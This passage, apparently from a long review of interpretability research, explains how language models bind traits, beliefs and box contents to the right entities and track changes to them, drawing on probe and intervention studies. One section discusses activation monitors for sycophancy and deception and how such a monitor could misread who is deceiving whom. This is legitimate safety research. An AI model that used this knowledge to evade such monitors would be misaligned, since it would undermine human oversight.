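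Their texts described eight characters in turn, with several sentences on each that conveyed one of 15 traits. For example, one character keeps going over conversations hours after they end. At each full stop, a probe predicted the trait of every character mentioned so far. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

The probe had several sets of weights, called slots, and learned which slot to use for each combination of full stop and character. With only one slot, it had to use the same directions in the model's activations for every character, and it was right 29.7% of the time. A second slot raised this to 47.0%, a third to 54.2% and a fourth to 56.3%. These averages are low because they include characters described many sentences earlier, whose traits had mostly faded from the vector.

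The probe learned to use one slot for the character being described and another for the previous character. The two slots were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" have largely unrelated directions. One vector can therefore hold both characters' traits without blending them. The other slots held a little information about more distant characters, especially the first one in the text.

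The current and previous slots also appeared in Llama-3.3-70B and the very small Qwen3-0.6B. To check that the probe's design had not produced the slots, the researchers trained a separate classifier for every combination of full stop and character. The classifiers' accuracy followed the same pattern. It was high for the current character, lower for the previous one and much lower for earlier ones.

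### What models use the previous-character slot for

The researchers then tested what Qwen3-32B does with this information, using a simpler list that gave six characters one trait each. The list included a tall Alice, a cool Bob, a funny Carol and a brave David, in that order, and one question was who came after Alice. In a second version, Alice and Carol traded places, so David came after Alice. The researchers copied the activations for the sentences about Bob and David from the second version into the first. Those sentences have the same wording in both versions and differ only in what precedes them, yet the model shifted from "Bob" towards "David", so it was using the record of the previous character. Copying attention keys had more effect than copying values, as expected if the model searches for a word marked "the previous character is Alice".

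The model also uses the slot to compare neighbouring characters. When asked whether any adjacent characters in this list have opposite traits, it should answer "no". At the word "cool", the researchers added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the one for "the previous character is tall". This made "yes" more likely, and the reverse change made it less likely. Changing the input to the MLPs produced this effect, but changing the keys and values did not. The model therefore seems to compare the traits within a single token's vector, where both are available.

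For plain factual questions, however, the model did not use the slot. The researchers changed Alice's trait and asked whether any character was tall. Copying the activations at Alice's own words changed the answer, but copying those at Bob's words, which also recorded Alice's trait, had almost no effect. The result was the same when the task was to name the tall character. Each test had 200 trials.

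Ignoring the slot may help the model avoid binding errors. The model stores the fact that the previous character is tall on Bob's words. If it searched both slots for "tall", it might find a match on Bob's words and wrongly answer "Bob". This explanation does not apply when the question is whether anyone is tall, because finding the trait in either slot would give the right answer.

Further evidence suggests that models return to the original words when a question requires a fact. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts in which two entities each had a real colour and a different colour in a painting. A probe at one entity's word could read the other entity's colours almost as well as that entity's own, and the small difference disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. A model relying on that word alone would have trouble telling the colours apart, so the paper concludes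 that the model instead re-reads each link from its source.

### Slots in a conversation

When the user and the assistant took turns describing eight characters, a chat model's two main slots stood for the current and the previous character, whoever was speaking, rather than one being reserved for the user and the other for the assistant. However, characters described by the user left slightly stronger traces in later text, and one of the minor slots held earlier characters described by the same speaker. Only the minor slots varied between model families.

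In another version, the user and the assistant each described themselves in one turn. The probe found these traits in the same slots as the traits of invented characters, and about as accurately. Llama-3.3-70B and the larger Qwen3-235B also did not treat self-descriptions differently. At least for personality traits, these models seem to handle "I wake at dawn" much as they handle "Ryan wakes at dawn". If they have a more permanent record of which facts concern the user, it is somewhere that was not tested with this method. This is relevant to explaining how a model can mistake its own message for the user's.

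### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Separate slots let a vector hold one fact about the current character and one about the previous character. Cases where two people have different relations to the same word are harder. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who consumes" with a single word, with no chance to reason first.

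People find this easy, but adding up features fails here. Suppose Alice prepares food and consumes drinks, while Bob prepares drinks and consumes food. Both "food" and "drinks" then go with Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming. The grid that Dai and colleagues found would not help if the model only added its coordinates. "Food" belongs in the cells for Alice preparing, (1, 1), and Bob consuming, (2, 2). "Drinks" belongs in the cells for Bob preparing, (2, 1), and Alice consuming, (1, 2). Both pairs add up to (3, 3), so the sums would not distinguish the two words.

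Qwen3-32B barely beat chance on 400 such prompts. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes. Even 75% accuracy would not show that a model had understood the sentences, because a model that stored only one link per object could average 75% by answering two of the four possible questions correctly and guessing the other two.

Two control conditions make it likely that the shared word was the problem. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has the same two people and one object. In that sentence, the model can store "prepared food" at "Alice" and "consumed food" at "Bob", so no single word has to hold both links. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the models failed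 to form the links or formed them but could not retrieve them.

The best commercial models mostly succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, were the most consistent, and each did better than the weaker or older model from the same company. Their successors will probably do at least as well. Nobody outside those companies can inspect the models' activations, so how they do it is unknown. The researchers suggest three possibilities. The models may combine each person with a verb into a single direction, such as "Alice-prepares", as a tensor product would. They may put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another. Or they may avoid the problem by storing one link at "food" and the other at the full stop.

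A model that reasons in text before answering can avoid this weakness more simply, by rewriting the sentence as two separate ones. The weakness therefore matters most when a model answers immediately, or when it misreads a sentence and never goes back to it.

### Information that the model doesn't use

In the list experiments, the model could safely ignore its second copy of Alice's trait because the original was still available at her own words. A model can also have the right information and still answer wrongly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, in which a letter counts as a match only if it is the same as the letter N places earlier. In "r, t, k, r" with N = 2, the last letter is a lure, because the earlier "r" is three places back instead of two. When N was 2, the typical model accepted 79% of lures that were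 one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

The models' activations nevertheless contained the right answer, so their mistakes on lures were errors in using it. Given one match and one lure, a simple probe ranked the match higher practically every time, while the models' own preferences did so only 63% of the time. The probe also correctly identified 95% of the lures that had fooled the models.

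Gong then tested two remedies. The first was to sharpen attention in the most important heads. The softmax formula suggests this should reduce cross-talk, but it barely helped, apparently because the leak comes from many heads in many layers. The second was to remove half of the letter information from every earlier item except the right one, which improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. This result is strong evidence that competing content causes the errors, but the method isn't a practical fix because the experimenter has to know which item is the right one.

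The layer where a probe reads information best can also differ from the layers where changing that information affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could best read how expert a conversation partner was at layer 8 of a model, but changing that information there had no effect on the output, while making the same change past the middle of the network did. The experiment used one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other models.

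This gap complicates a suggestion by the researchers who found the slots that models might use separate slots to hold several points of view at once, such as what is true, what the user believes and what the model is trying to make the user believe. If so, a monitor could look for sycophancy by checking whether the user's opinion is present in the activations behind an answer that the model presents as independent. This is still a hypothesis, because their experiments tested traits like being tall or brave, not beliefs, and included no sycophantic or deceptive answers. Finding the user's opinion there would also prove little, because a model has to represent an opinion even to disagree with it. A monitor would need evidence that changing the opinion changes the answer.

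To detect deception, a monitor would also have to get the roles right. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) points out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. The study examined the part of three models' activations that reflects what they are about to say. Pushing along certain directions there changed what a model said about who did what to whom, but not how the model itself assigned the roles. A monitor that read only those directions could report the right concepts but be wrong about who is deceiving whom.

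## What happens when the facts change?

People change their minds, users revise their requests, and characters in stories learn they were wrong. A model then has to undo a link it has already stored. Smolensky's scheme would subtract the old pair, but a transformer can't do this, because the vectors for an earlier sentence never change in response to a later one. It has to store the change elsewhere and use it to override the original link. The experiments on how models do this use objects in boxes instead of beliefs.

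### The boxes task

The standard test comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). In a short version, Box 1 contains the book, Box 2 the apple and Box 4 the brain. Three instructions follow: move the book into Box 2, put the bell into Box 4, and move the bell and the brain into Box 5. The model then has to complete the sentence "Box 2 contains" with the apple and the book. Box 4, which held the brain and then the bell as well, is now empty. Full items have seven boxes and up to twelve instructions.

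Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that a probe could read the contents of about 75% of the beakers in a similar task with coloured liquids. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of those cases were trivial, because the beaker had not changed or had ended up empty. On the rest, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. In their own task, they therefore chose objects at random, left out any instruction that simply empties a box, and reported accuracy separately by how many instructions had affected the box.

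When Kim and Schuster tested whether language models could track the contents of boxes in 2023, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated what the boxes had contained at the start. GPT-3.5 did better, but after seven changes to a box it listed the contents correctly only a little over a quarter of the time. Kim and Schuster suspected that it did better because its training had included a lot of code, in which variables often change value. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later supported this explanation with results from open models.

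The boxes task may exaggerate the difficulty of tracking changes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People answered 75% of open questions and 79% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A model with 410 million parameters matched them on the multiple-choice questions, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect on both types of question. The people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, so they couldn't study it. The questions were also about where an object was, whereas those in the boxes task are about what a box contains. The last statement about an object is often enough to determine where it is, but the contents of a box can depend on several statements.

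### A running picture or a late lookup?

A model could succeed on these tasks in two ways. It might update a representation of the world after every sentence, so that the answer is ready before the question is asked. Or it might store each statement separately and combine the relevant ones only after reading which box the question is about.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a running record of where every object is in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, two open models from Meta. They trained probes on the last word before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted where every object was, with eight options for each object (the seven boxes or nowhere). Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box being asked about. Counting only objects mentioned in the text, accuracy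 in CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 for the first set but reached about 0.9 for the second.

These two numbers are not directly comparable, since guessing gives about 0.12 with eight options and 0.5 with two. The gap is still large, and the 70B model showed the same pattern. A model could also store a running picture elsewhere, for instance at the box number in each instruction, so Tang and colleagues trained probes to read a box's current contents at those points. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At the final word, the figures were 63% and 57%.

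After reading the question, the models seem to gather the relevant statements in parallel rather than replay the changes in order. If they replayed one change in each group of layers, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Instead, probes for both did best at around the same layers. But most of this evidence consists of probes failing to find something, and the models could keep a running record of each box's contents in a form that simple probes can't read.

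### Removal tags

Gathering statements in parallel works well when objects are only added. "Put the watch into Box 1" links the watch to the box much as an opening description would, and the models retrieve the watch with the same kind of positional signal as in texts where nothing changes. Removal is harder because the models have to leave out an object that an earlier sentence linked to the box.

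Tang and colleagues measured how CodeLlama-13B's next-word score for an object changed when they added a sentence removing that object. Adding "Remove the apple from Box 0" raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the apple's much less, so the apple fell in the ranking. The apple also fell, though less far, when the sentence removed it from a different box than the one in the question, which suggests that the effect depended only partly on which box was named.

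To find its source, the researchers trained probes to read whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. The probes could read this at both the object ("apple") and the box number ("0") in the removal sentence. When the researchers erased this information at the box number, the model still left the apple out, but when they erased it at the object, the model listed the apple again. The model was therefore relying on a tag that marked the apple as removed without specifying which box it had left.

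In the original task, this shortcut does no harm. Each object occurs in only one box, so an apple that someone takes out of its box is nowhere. Tang and colleagues predicted that models would fail in three situations that the original task leaves out, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag brought it back:

| Situation | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
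|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The hat example is a slightly unfair test, because someone told to take a hat out of a box that doesn't contain it might assume the speaker meant the other box. The pill example has no such ambiguity. A sentence about Box 0 causes the model to omit the pill in Box 3 from its answer, so the model has failed to bind the removal to the right box.

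For the repair, the researchers erased the tag in whichever single layer worked best. The repair worked well for the hat and the pill, which is good evidence that the tag caused most of those errors. It worked less well for the peach in the smaller model, probably because the model must also work out which of the two instructions came later. The 70B model's 50% means little, because the model made this mistake in only about three of the 300 texts.

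The failure rates come from base models that continued a text without instructions or examples. With instructions and two worked examples, the 70B model's accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed once rose from 29% to 91%. Worked examples also seemed to alter the removal mechanism in some models. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how well current chat models perform.

### Swaps

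*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied a change that a removal tag couldn't handle. In the example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. The model is then told to swap the items in Box S and Box R, and asked what Box R contains. All three objects are still present, so the model can't find the answer by leaving out a removed object.

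A model with a running picture would link Box R to the sock as soon as it read about the swap. Oh and Demberg proposed that models instead keep the original links, remember the swap, and apply it when they look up the answer. Suppose each box shares a binding ID with its original object, numbered 0, 1 and 2. After a swap of boxes i and j, a question about box k leads the model to look for the object with the number

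ρ(k) = j if k = i, i if k = j, and k otherwise.

The swap with Box S changes Box R's number from 0 to 1. The model then finds the object that has had the number 1 from the start, the sock.

They tested this with interchange interventions, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the answer, without passing through the boxes named in the swap. They also copied activations from a text that paired the boxes and objects differently. Copying activations at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about one box, while copying them at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect and changed the answers about all three. If the model had worked out what every box contained by the full stop, copying activations from there should have changed all three answers too.

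The model needed only 38 of its 672 attention heads for most of this. When the other heads were replaced by their average output, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads gave 0.34, about the same as the 0.33 expected from guessing among three objects. In three other models from Google and Meta, circuits of 40 to 83 heads recovered at least 85% of the full model's accuracy.

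One group of attention heads works as a pointer. Oh and Demberg changed the binding ID that these heads use for lookup in Gemma-2-9B, and the heads' attention moved towards the other box and its object. When they also changed the IDs on the words in the text to match, the effect almost disappeared. Similarly, a second swap of tags had restored the right answers in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. In the Llama models, the second change did not cancel the first, so those models must implement the lookup somewhat differently.

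Both papers conclude that models leave the original statements as they are and work out the effect of a change mainly when they reach the question. Tang and colleagues suspected that models do this because the instructions name the objects, which makes it unnecessary to keep track of the current state while reading. The swap sentence doesn't name any objects, yet the models still applied the change late, so that can't be the whole explanation.

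The papers differ on whether the change is attached to an object or a box. The removal tag applies to an object wherever it is, while the swap redirects particular boxes. This may reflect what each task requires, since a model that ignored the boxes could do well on the original removal task but not on swaps. Oh and Demberg did not test removals. They got similar results when they added more boxes and a distracting second swap, but they did not test a long series of swaps in which each one depends on those before it.

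### Why a long series of changes is hard

Suppose Ann and Bob swap rooms, then Bob and Carol, then Carol and Ann, and so on. Where each person ends up depends on the whole sequence. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why this is a problem for a model that updates its record of who is where after each swap. Information in a transformer can only move up through the layers. If each new state depends on the previous one, the model must compute it in a higher layer, and eventually it runs out of layers.

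A model can postpone this by combining changes before applying them. It could merge 1,000 swaps into 500 pairs, then 250 groups of four, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that, for some tasks of this kind, the number of layers has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of changes. These proofs show that suitable networks exist, but training may not produce them.

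Complexity theory gives a more general limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those solvable in a fixed number of highly parallel steps. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five items is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, although this is unproven. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can track five people through an arbitrarily long series of room swaps without writing out intermediate steps.

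This limit applies only to some kinds of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) distinguishes four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, a value never changes once the text has set it. At the second, a new value replaces the old one. At the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when a program adds 5 to x. At the hardest, variables can take each other's values.

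"Ann now thinks the key is in the cupboard" belongs to the second level, because the latest statement about Ann's belief is enough to determine what she believes. "Ann now wants whatever Bob wanted" belongs to the fourth level. Belief changes in ordinary text are probably more often like the first example, so the theoretical limit should rarely matter for them.

### How written-out reasoning helps

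If a model writes down where everyone is after each swap, it can read that text back in at its lowest layer, so all its layers are available for the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, under the same conjecture, a transformer of fixed depth can track rearrangements of five items only if it writes out intermediate steps.

Language models can track changes much more accurately when they write out their reasoning. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B two successive rearrangements of five items and asked for the result. The model solved 3 of 100 problems when it answered immediately and 96 of 100 when it wrote out its reasoning. When it answered immediately, it typically gave the latest rearrangement as the answer, as if the first had never happened.

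The theoretical limit can't explain this failure, because it concerns arbitrarily long series of changes and this one had only two. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning also helps by shortening the distance over which information has to last. In their models, the information at the box number faded as more instructions followed. This explanation fits additions better than removals, because for removals the models relied on the tag at the object, which lasted longer.

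Current reasoning models vary widely in how well they track long series of changes. Lee gave ten models five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five right, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon got four each, and Grok 4.7 got one. The other four models got none, even though one document ended with everyone back where they started. Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000, so its reasoning grew almost in proportion to the number of swaps.

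On the benchmark by Petty and colleagues, Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, their performance fell to chance as the inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This may be partly because they ran out of tokens for reasoning. Lee ran some of the third-level problems with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Opus was right on all 17 problems it finished and ran out of tokens on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol ran out on only 2 of 30 but got just one right, so it had evidently lost track.

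Another remedy is to have the model list the changes and let an ordinary program apply them. Lee tested seven models with and without this method on 1,000 swaps, and all seven got every document right with it. But the method depends on the text stating each change clearly. On questions about free conversation, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 95% on its own and 86% with the program. People often reveal changes in their beliefs and goals in conversation, so this remedy seems less promising for tracking those changes.

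### "Ann no longer wants tea"

Applying the findings about removal to beliefs and goals is an untested extrapolation. Suppose a text says that Ann wants tea and Bob wants tea, and then that Ann no longer wants tea. This has the same form as the example with two pills. If a model puts a removal tag on "tea" that doesn't specify whose wish has changed, the prediction is that it will tend to leave out tea when asked what Bob wants.

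An experimenter could compare the model's answers about Bob with its answers about him when the text says that Ann no longer wants cake. If the model mentioned tea less often after the sentence about tea, the experimenter could erase the tag at "tea" in that sentence and see whether this restored Bob's wish in the model's answers. If Ann later asked for tea again, the text would resemble the peach example, which the 70B model almost always handled correctly.

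Models may make fewer errors with people than with boxes. Training data must contain many passages in which one person changes their mind and another doesn't, but probably very few about pills in numbered boxes. A model that reasons in writing could also write down that Bob still wants tea before it answers. If the error did occur, it would be easy to miss in a summary, because everything about Ann would be correct.

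## How do language models work out which character believes what?

Most of the experiments on boxes, capitals and colours used links that the text states outright. A model often has to infer a character's beliefs, because a story may describe only what people did and could see. Prakash and colleagues traced how open language models look up a character's belief and how they take into account what one character saw another do.

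### The CausalToM stories

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and want.) In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the instructions, characters have a belief about a container only if they filled it themselves or saw someone else fill it. Carla therefore believes that the cup contains coffee, but a model asked what she believes the bottle contains should answer "unknown".

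Some stories also state who can see whom. If Bob can see what Carla does but she can't see what he does, Bob also knows about the coffee, while Carla still doesn't know about the beer.

The researchers needed new stories because interchange interventions require pairs of stories that differ in exactly one respect. In BigToM, an existing set of belief stories, changing one event can make the rest of the story incoherent. For example, if a story ends with a flood caused by someone opening a gate, the ending makes no sense when the gate stays closed. In CausalToM, their new set, the researchers could change any character, container or drink separately, using 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks.

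Nobody in these simple stories secretly swaps a drink, so every belief a character holds is true. The stories therefore test only whether a model can separate what a character knows from what they don't know, which is easier than separating a false belief from reality.

### How a lookback works

A lookback works like a cloakroom. The attendant writes the same number on two tickets, pins one to the coat and gives the other to the coat's owner. Later, the owner's ticket is enough to find the coat. In a model, the original number corresponds to the source, the ticket on the coat to the address, the coat to the payload, and the owner's ticket to the pointer.

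The address and the payload are both in the vector of an earlier token, and the pointer is in the vector of a later one. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. If the query and key match, the head copies the payload to the later token's vector.

This scheme lets the model label the contents of each sentence once, before it reaches the question, and then fetch only the information required to answer it.

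To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses two lookbacks in a row. The first, the binding lookback, starts from ordering IDs that mark Carla as the second character and the cup as the second container. The model copies both IDs to the word "coffee", where they serve as an address, and to the end of the question, where they serve as a pointer. The payload is another ordering ID, which marks coffee as the second drink.

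In the second step, the answer lookback, this new tag becomes the pointer. It matches the tag at "coffee", and the payload is the word itself.

The researchers mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They found the following sequence:

| Layers | Place in the text | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" | Second character, second container |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | Copies of both tags, and the tag for the second drink |
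| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | Pointer to the second drink |
| After 56 | Last token of the prompt | The word "coffee" |

The model fetches the word between layers 52 and 56. Before layer 52, the intervention couldn't transfer the answer from the last token's vector.

### An answer that fits neither story

The most convincing experiment tested the pointer. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the correct answer to a question about Carla's cup is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob then fills his bottle with another new drink. The correct answer to the same question is now "tea".

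Researchers copied the vector at the last token from the model's run on the second story into its run on the original. The model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories when they copied the vector after layer 56, and consistently answered "beer" when they copied it between layers 34 and 52.

The model's answer, "beer", is wrong for both stories and doesn't appear in the second. If the copied vector had contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". If it had identified Carla or the cup by name, the model would have answered "coffee". The result is hard to explain unless the vector contained something like a pointer to the first drink, which is the right answer in the second story but is beer in the original.

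The experiment can't show on its own whether the pointer refers to the first drink, the first character or the first container, because the three always go together in stories like these. In another test, the researchers changed only the character tags and froze the rest. The answer changed from "unknown" to a drink, so the model must represent the character separately from the container.

Two further experiments tested the binding lookback. In the first, the researchers reversed the order of the two story sentences, then copied the vector at each drink from the reversed version to the same drink in the original. This swapped the drinks' tags without changing the words. When done around layers 33 to 38, the swap made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee".

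In the second experiment, they swapped the tags at the characters and containers. When they froze the vectors at the drinks, the answer changed to "beer". When they let the change spread to the drinks, the model mostly gave its original answer, because the address and the pointer had changed together, as in Feng and Steinhardt's double swap.

### When one character can see another

If Bob can observe Carla, the model has to add her knowledge to his. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this with a third lookback. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own tag, which they call a visibility ID. One copy of the tag stays at that sentence and another goes to the later tokens. When the two match, the model retrieves the information it needs to answer as if Bob had seen Carla fill the cup.

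To test this, they used pairs of stories in which the character either could or could not see the other. They copied activations from the story with visibility into the one without it, and checked whether "unknown" changed to the right drink:

| Activations copied | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about visibility | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
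| Both | After 10 |

Between about layers 24 and 30, replacing the information in only the sentence or only the question was not enough, as expected if the model needs two matching copies. If the sentence simply passed its information to the question, at least one of the two places should contain it at every layer.

The researchers are unsure what the payload of this lookback is. They suspect that it is the ordering ID of the character being observed, which the model could use to look up what that character did. When they stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, including the one about the observed character's actions, the effect weakened even in layers where the model had already formed the character tags. This suggests that the model gathers information from the earlier text at the visibility sentence, but it doesn't identify that information.

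With only two characters, a model could answer correctly by tracking whether Bob can see Carla, whether he can see everyone, or whether he knows what is in every container. Adding a third character, Dan, would distinguish these possibilities, because Bob might see Carla but not Dan. The researchers tried stories with three characters, but none of their three models could reliably answer when visibility mattered, so they could not study the mechanism there. How a model keeps track of who saw what in a larger group is therefore still unknown.

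### How far the account generalises

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, built from a few templates and limited to those the model had answered correctly. Smaller models often failed, especially when they had to work out who had seen what. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, was right 95% of the time on stories without statements about visibility and 72% of the time on stories with them.

The main results also held in two other models, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The binding and answer lookbacks also appeared when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed stories with three characters, three containers and three contents, as long as no character could see another.

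The BigToM stories are a more demanding test because they include false beliefs. In one, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seemed to answer questions about these stories in much the same way. Copying a pointer in layers 33 to 51 from an unrelated story about a film or book with a "thrilling plot" changed its answer from one kind of milk to the other. The visibility experiment gave a similar pattern.

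Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because they couldn't repeat every experiment on BigToM. They also found that the model encoded the same kind of pointer in significantly different directions in the two sets of stories. This is a problem for monitoring beliefs in real text, because a tool fitted to one kind of story might miss the same information in another.

### Separating belief from fact

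*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on texts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. In one text, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. The models had to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true.

The researchers searched for a small set of directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief. When they copied these from a text with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. But the same directions had 87–95% of their full effect on answers about the real colour. They seem to be a general place for storing a value, whether it is someone's belief or a fact. (The "slot" in the paper's title refers to this store. Unlike the slots for current and previous characters, it isn't reserved for anyone.)

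A second set of directions, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with a belief or a fact. Steele and colleagues call this set a router. They tested it by copying the router from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. On questions that the model would normally have answered with the cup's real colour, it now gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, in all 90 test items. The colour from the other text never appeared, so the copied vector, like the one in the beer example, changed where the model retrieved its answer from rather than supplying the answer itself.

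Models also use the router when researchers aren't copying activations. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

The experiments also compared stated beliefs with inferred ones. In the inferred version, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting, so Carol should think the cup is blue. The directions that controlled one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74–97% of their usual effect in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. In about 99% of cases, changing whom Carol saw changed her inferred belief. Adding a sentence about who saw what hardly ever changed a stated belief. If a model inferred Carol's belief incorrectly, it would therefore attach the wrong colour to the right character, and better binding wouldn't correct the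 error.

But each belief-versus-fact text has only one believer. The router separates Anna's belief from reality, and these results don't show whether it would also separate her belief from Ben's. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they have not yet tested whether attention heads use it that way.

### Probes for the beliefs of self and others

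Earlier work used probes to look for beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories from BigToM, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true according to the main character, and another to predict whether it was true according to an all-knowing observer, or "oracle". If the main character, Noor, didn't see the almond milk being swapped in, the statement is false according to her but true according to the oracle.

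Probes could read the oracle's belief from many attention heads. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads contained enough information to distinguish all four combinations of the two beliefs, including whether Noor and the oracle agreed.

Zhu and colleagues treat the oracle's view as the model's own belief, but there may be a simpler explanation. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, trained similar probes on 12 models and got 95% accuracy for the oracle even with Pythia-70m, a tiny model. The probes could generally read the oracle's view from the first layers. A model that small is unlikely to have followed the story well, so its probe may have relied on a cue in the wording.

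Noor's belief was harder to decode, and accuracy varied much more between models. The best probes reached around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning on instructions or conversations raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in models with about 7 billion parameters but made little difference to Llama-2-70B. Probes trained on shuffled labels, a standard control, stayed at chance.

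The probes were also sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens before the statement or adding an irrelevant statement from another story lowered their accuracy on Noor's view. Saying explicitly that the question was about the end of the story didn't help, though it should have. The oracle probes stayed at about 95% or above. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. But the information may still have been there and moved to directions that the probe didn't cover, much as the pointers did between CausalToM and BigToM.

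Both teams then tried to change the models' answers. Zhu and colleagues pushed activations along the direction for "true for the character, false for the oracle". Bortoletto and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added that to the model. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly, with and without the character seeing the change:

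| Model | Intervention | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (Zhu) | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| | Steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B (Zhu) | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| | Steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat (Bortoletto) | None | 84% | 56% | 47% |
| | Steered | 97% | 94% | 91% |

Steering made the DeepSeek model much better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones, but barely changed the share of stories it got fully right, shown in the last column. The model may only have become more likely to say that the character is mistaken. Llama-2-13B-chat improved on both kinds of story, which that tendency can't explain. Its gains could still come partly from a general preference for right answers, because the researchers built the direction from right and wrong answers to questions of the same type.

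Neither set of probes tests whether the model binds each belief to the right person, because the labels only distinguish one character's view from the facts. A probe that succeeds on Noor might fail in a story where her colleague is also mistaken, but about something else.

### Answering for the wrong person

Nested questions are a better test because they name several people and the model has to track each one. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) examined both errors and correct answers from two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

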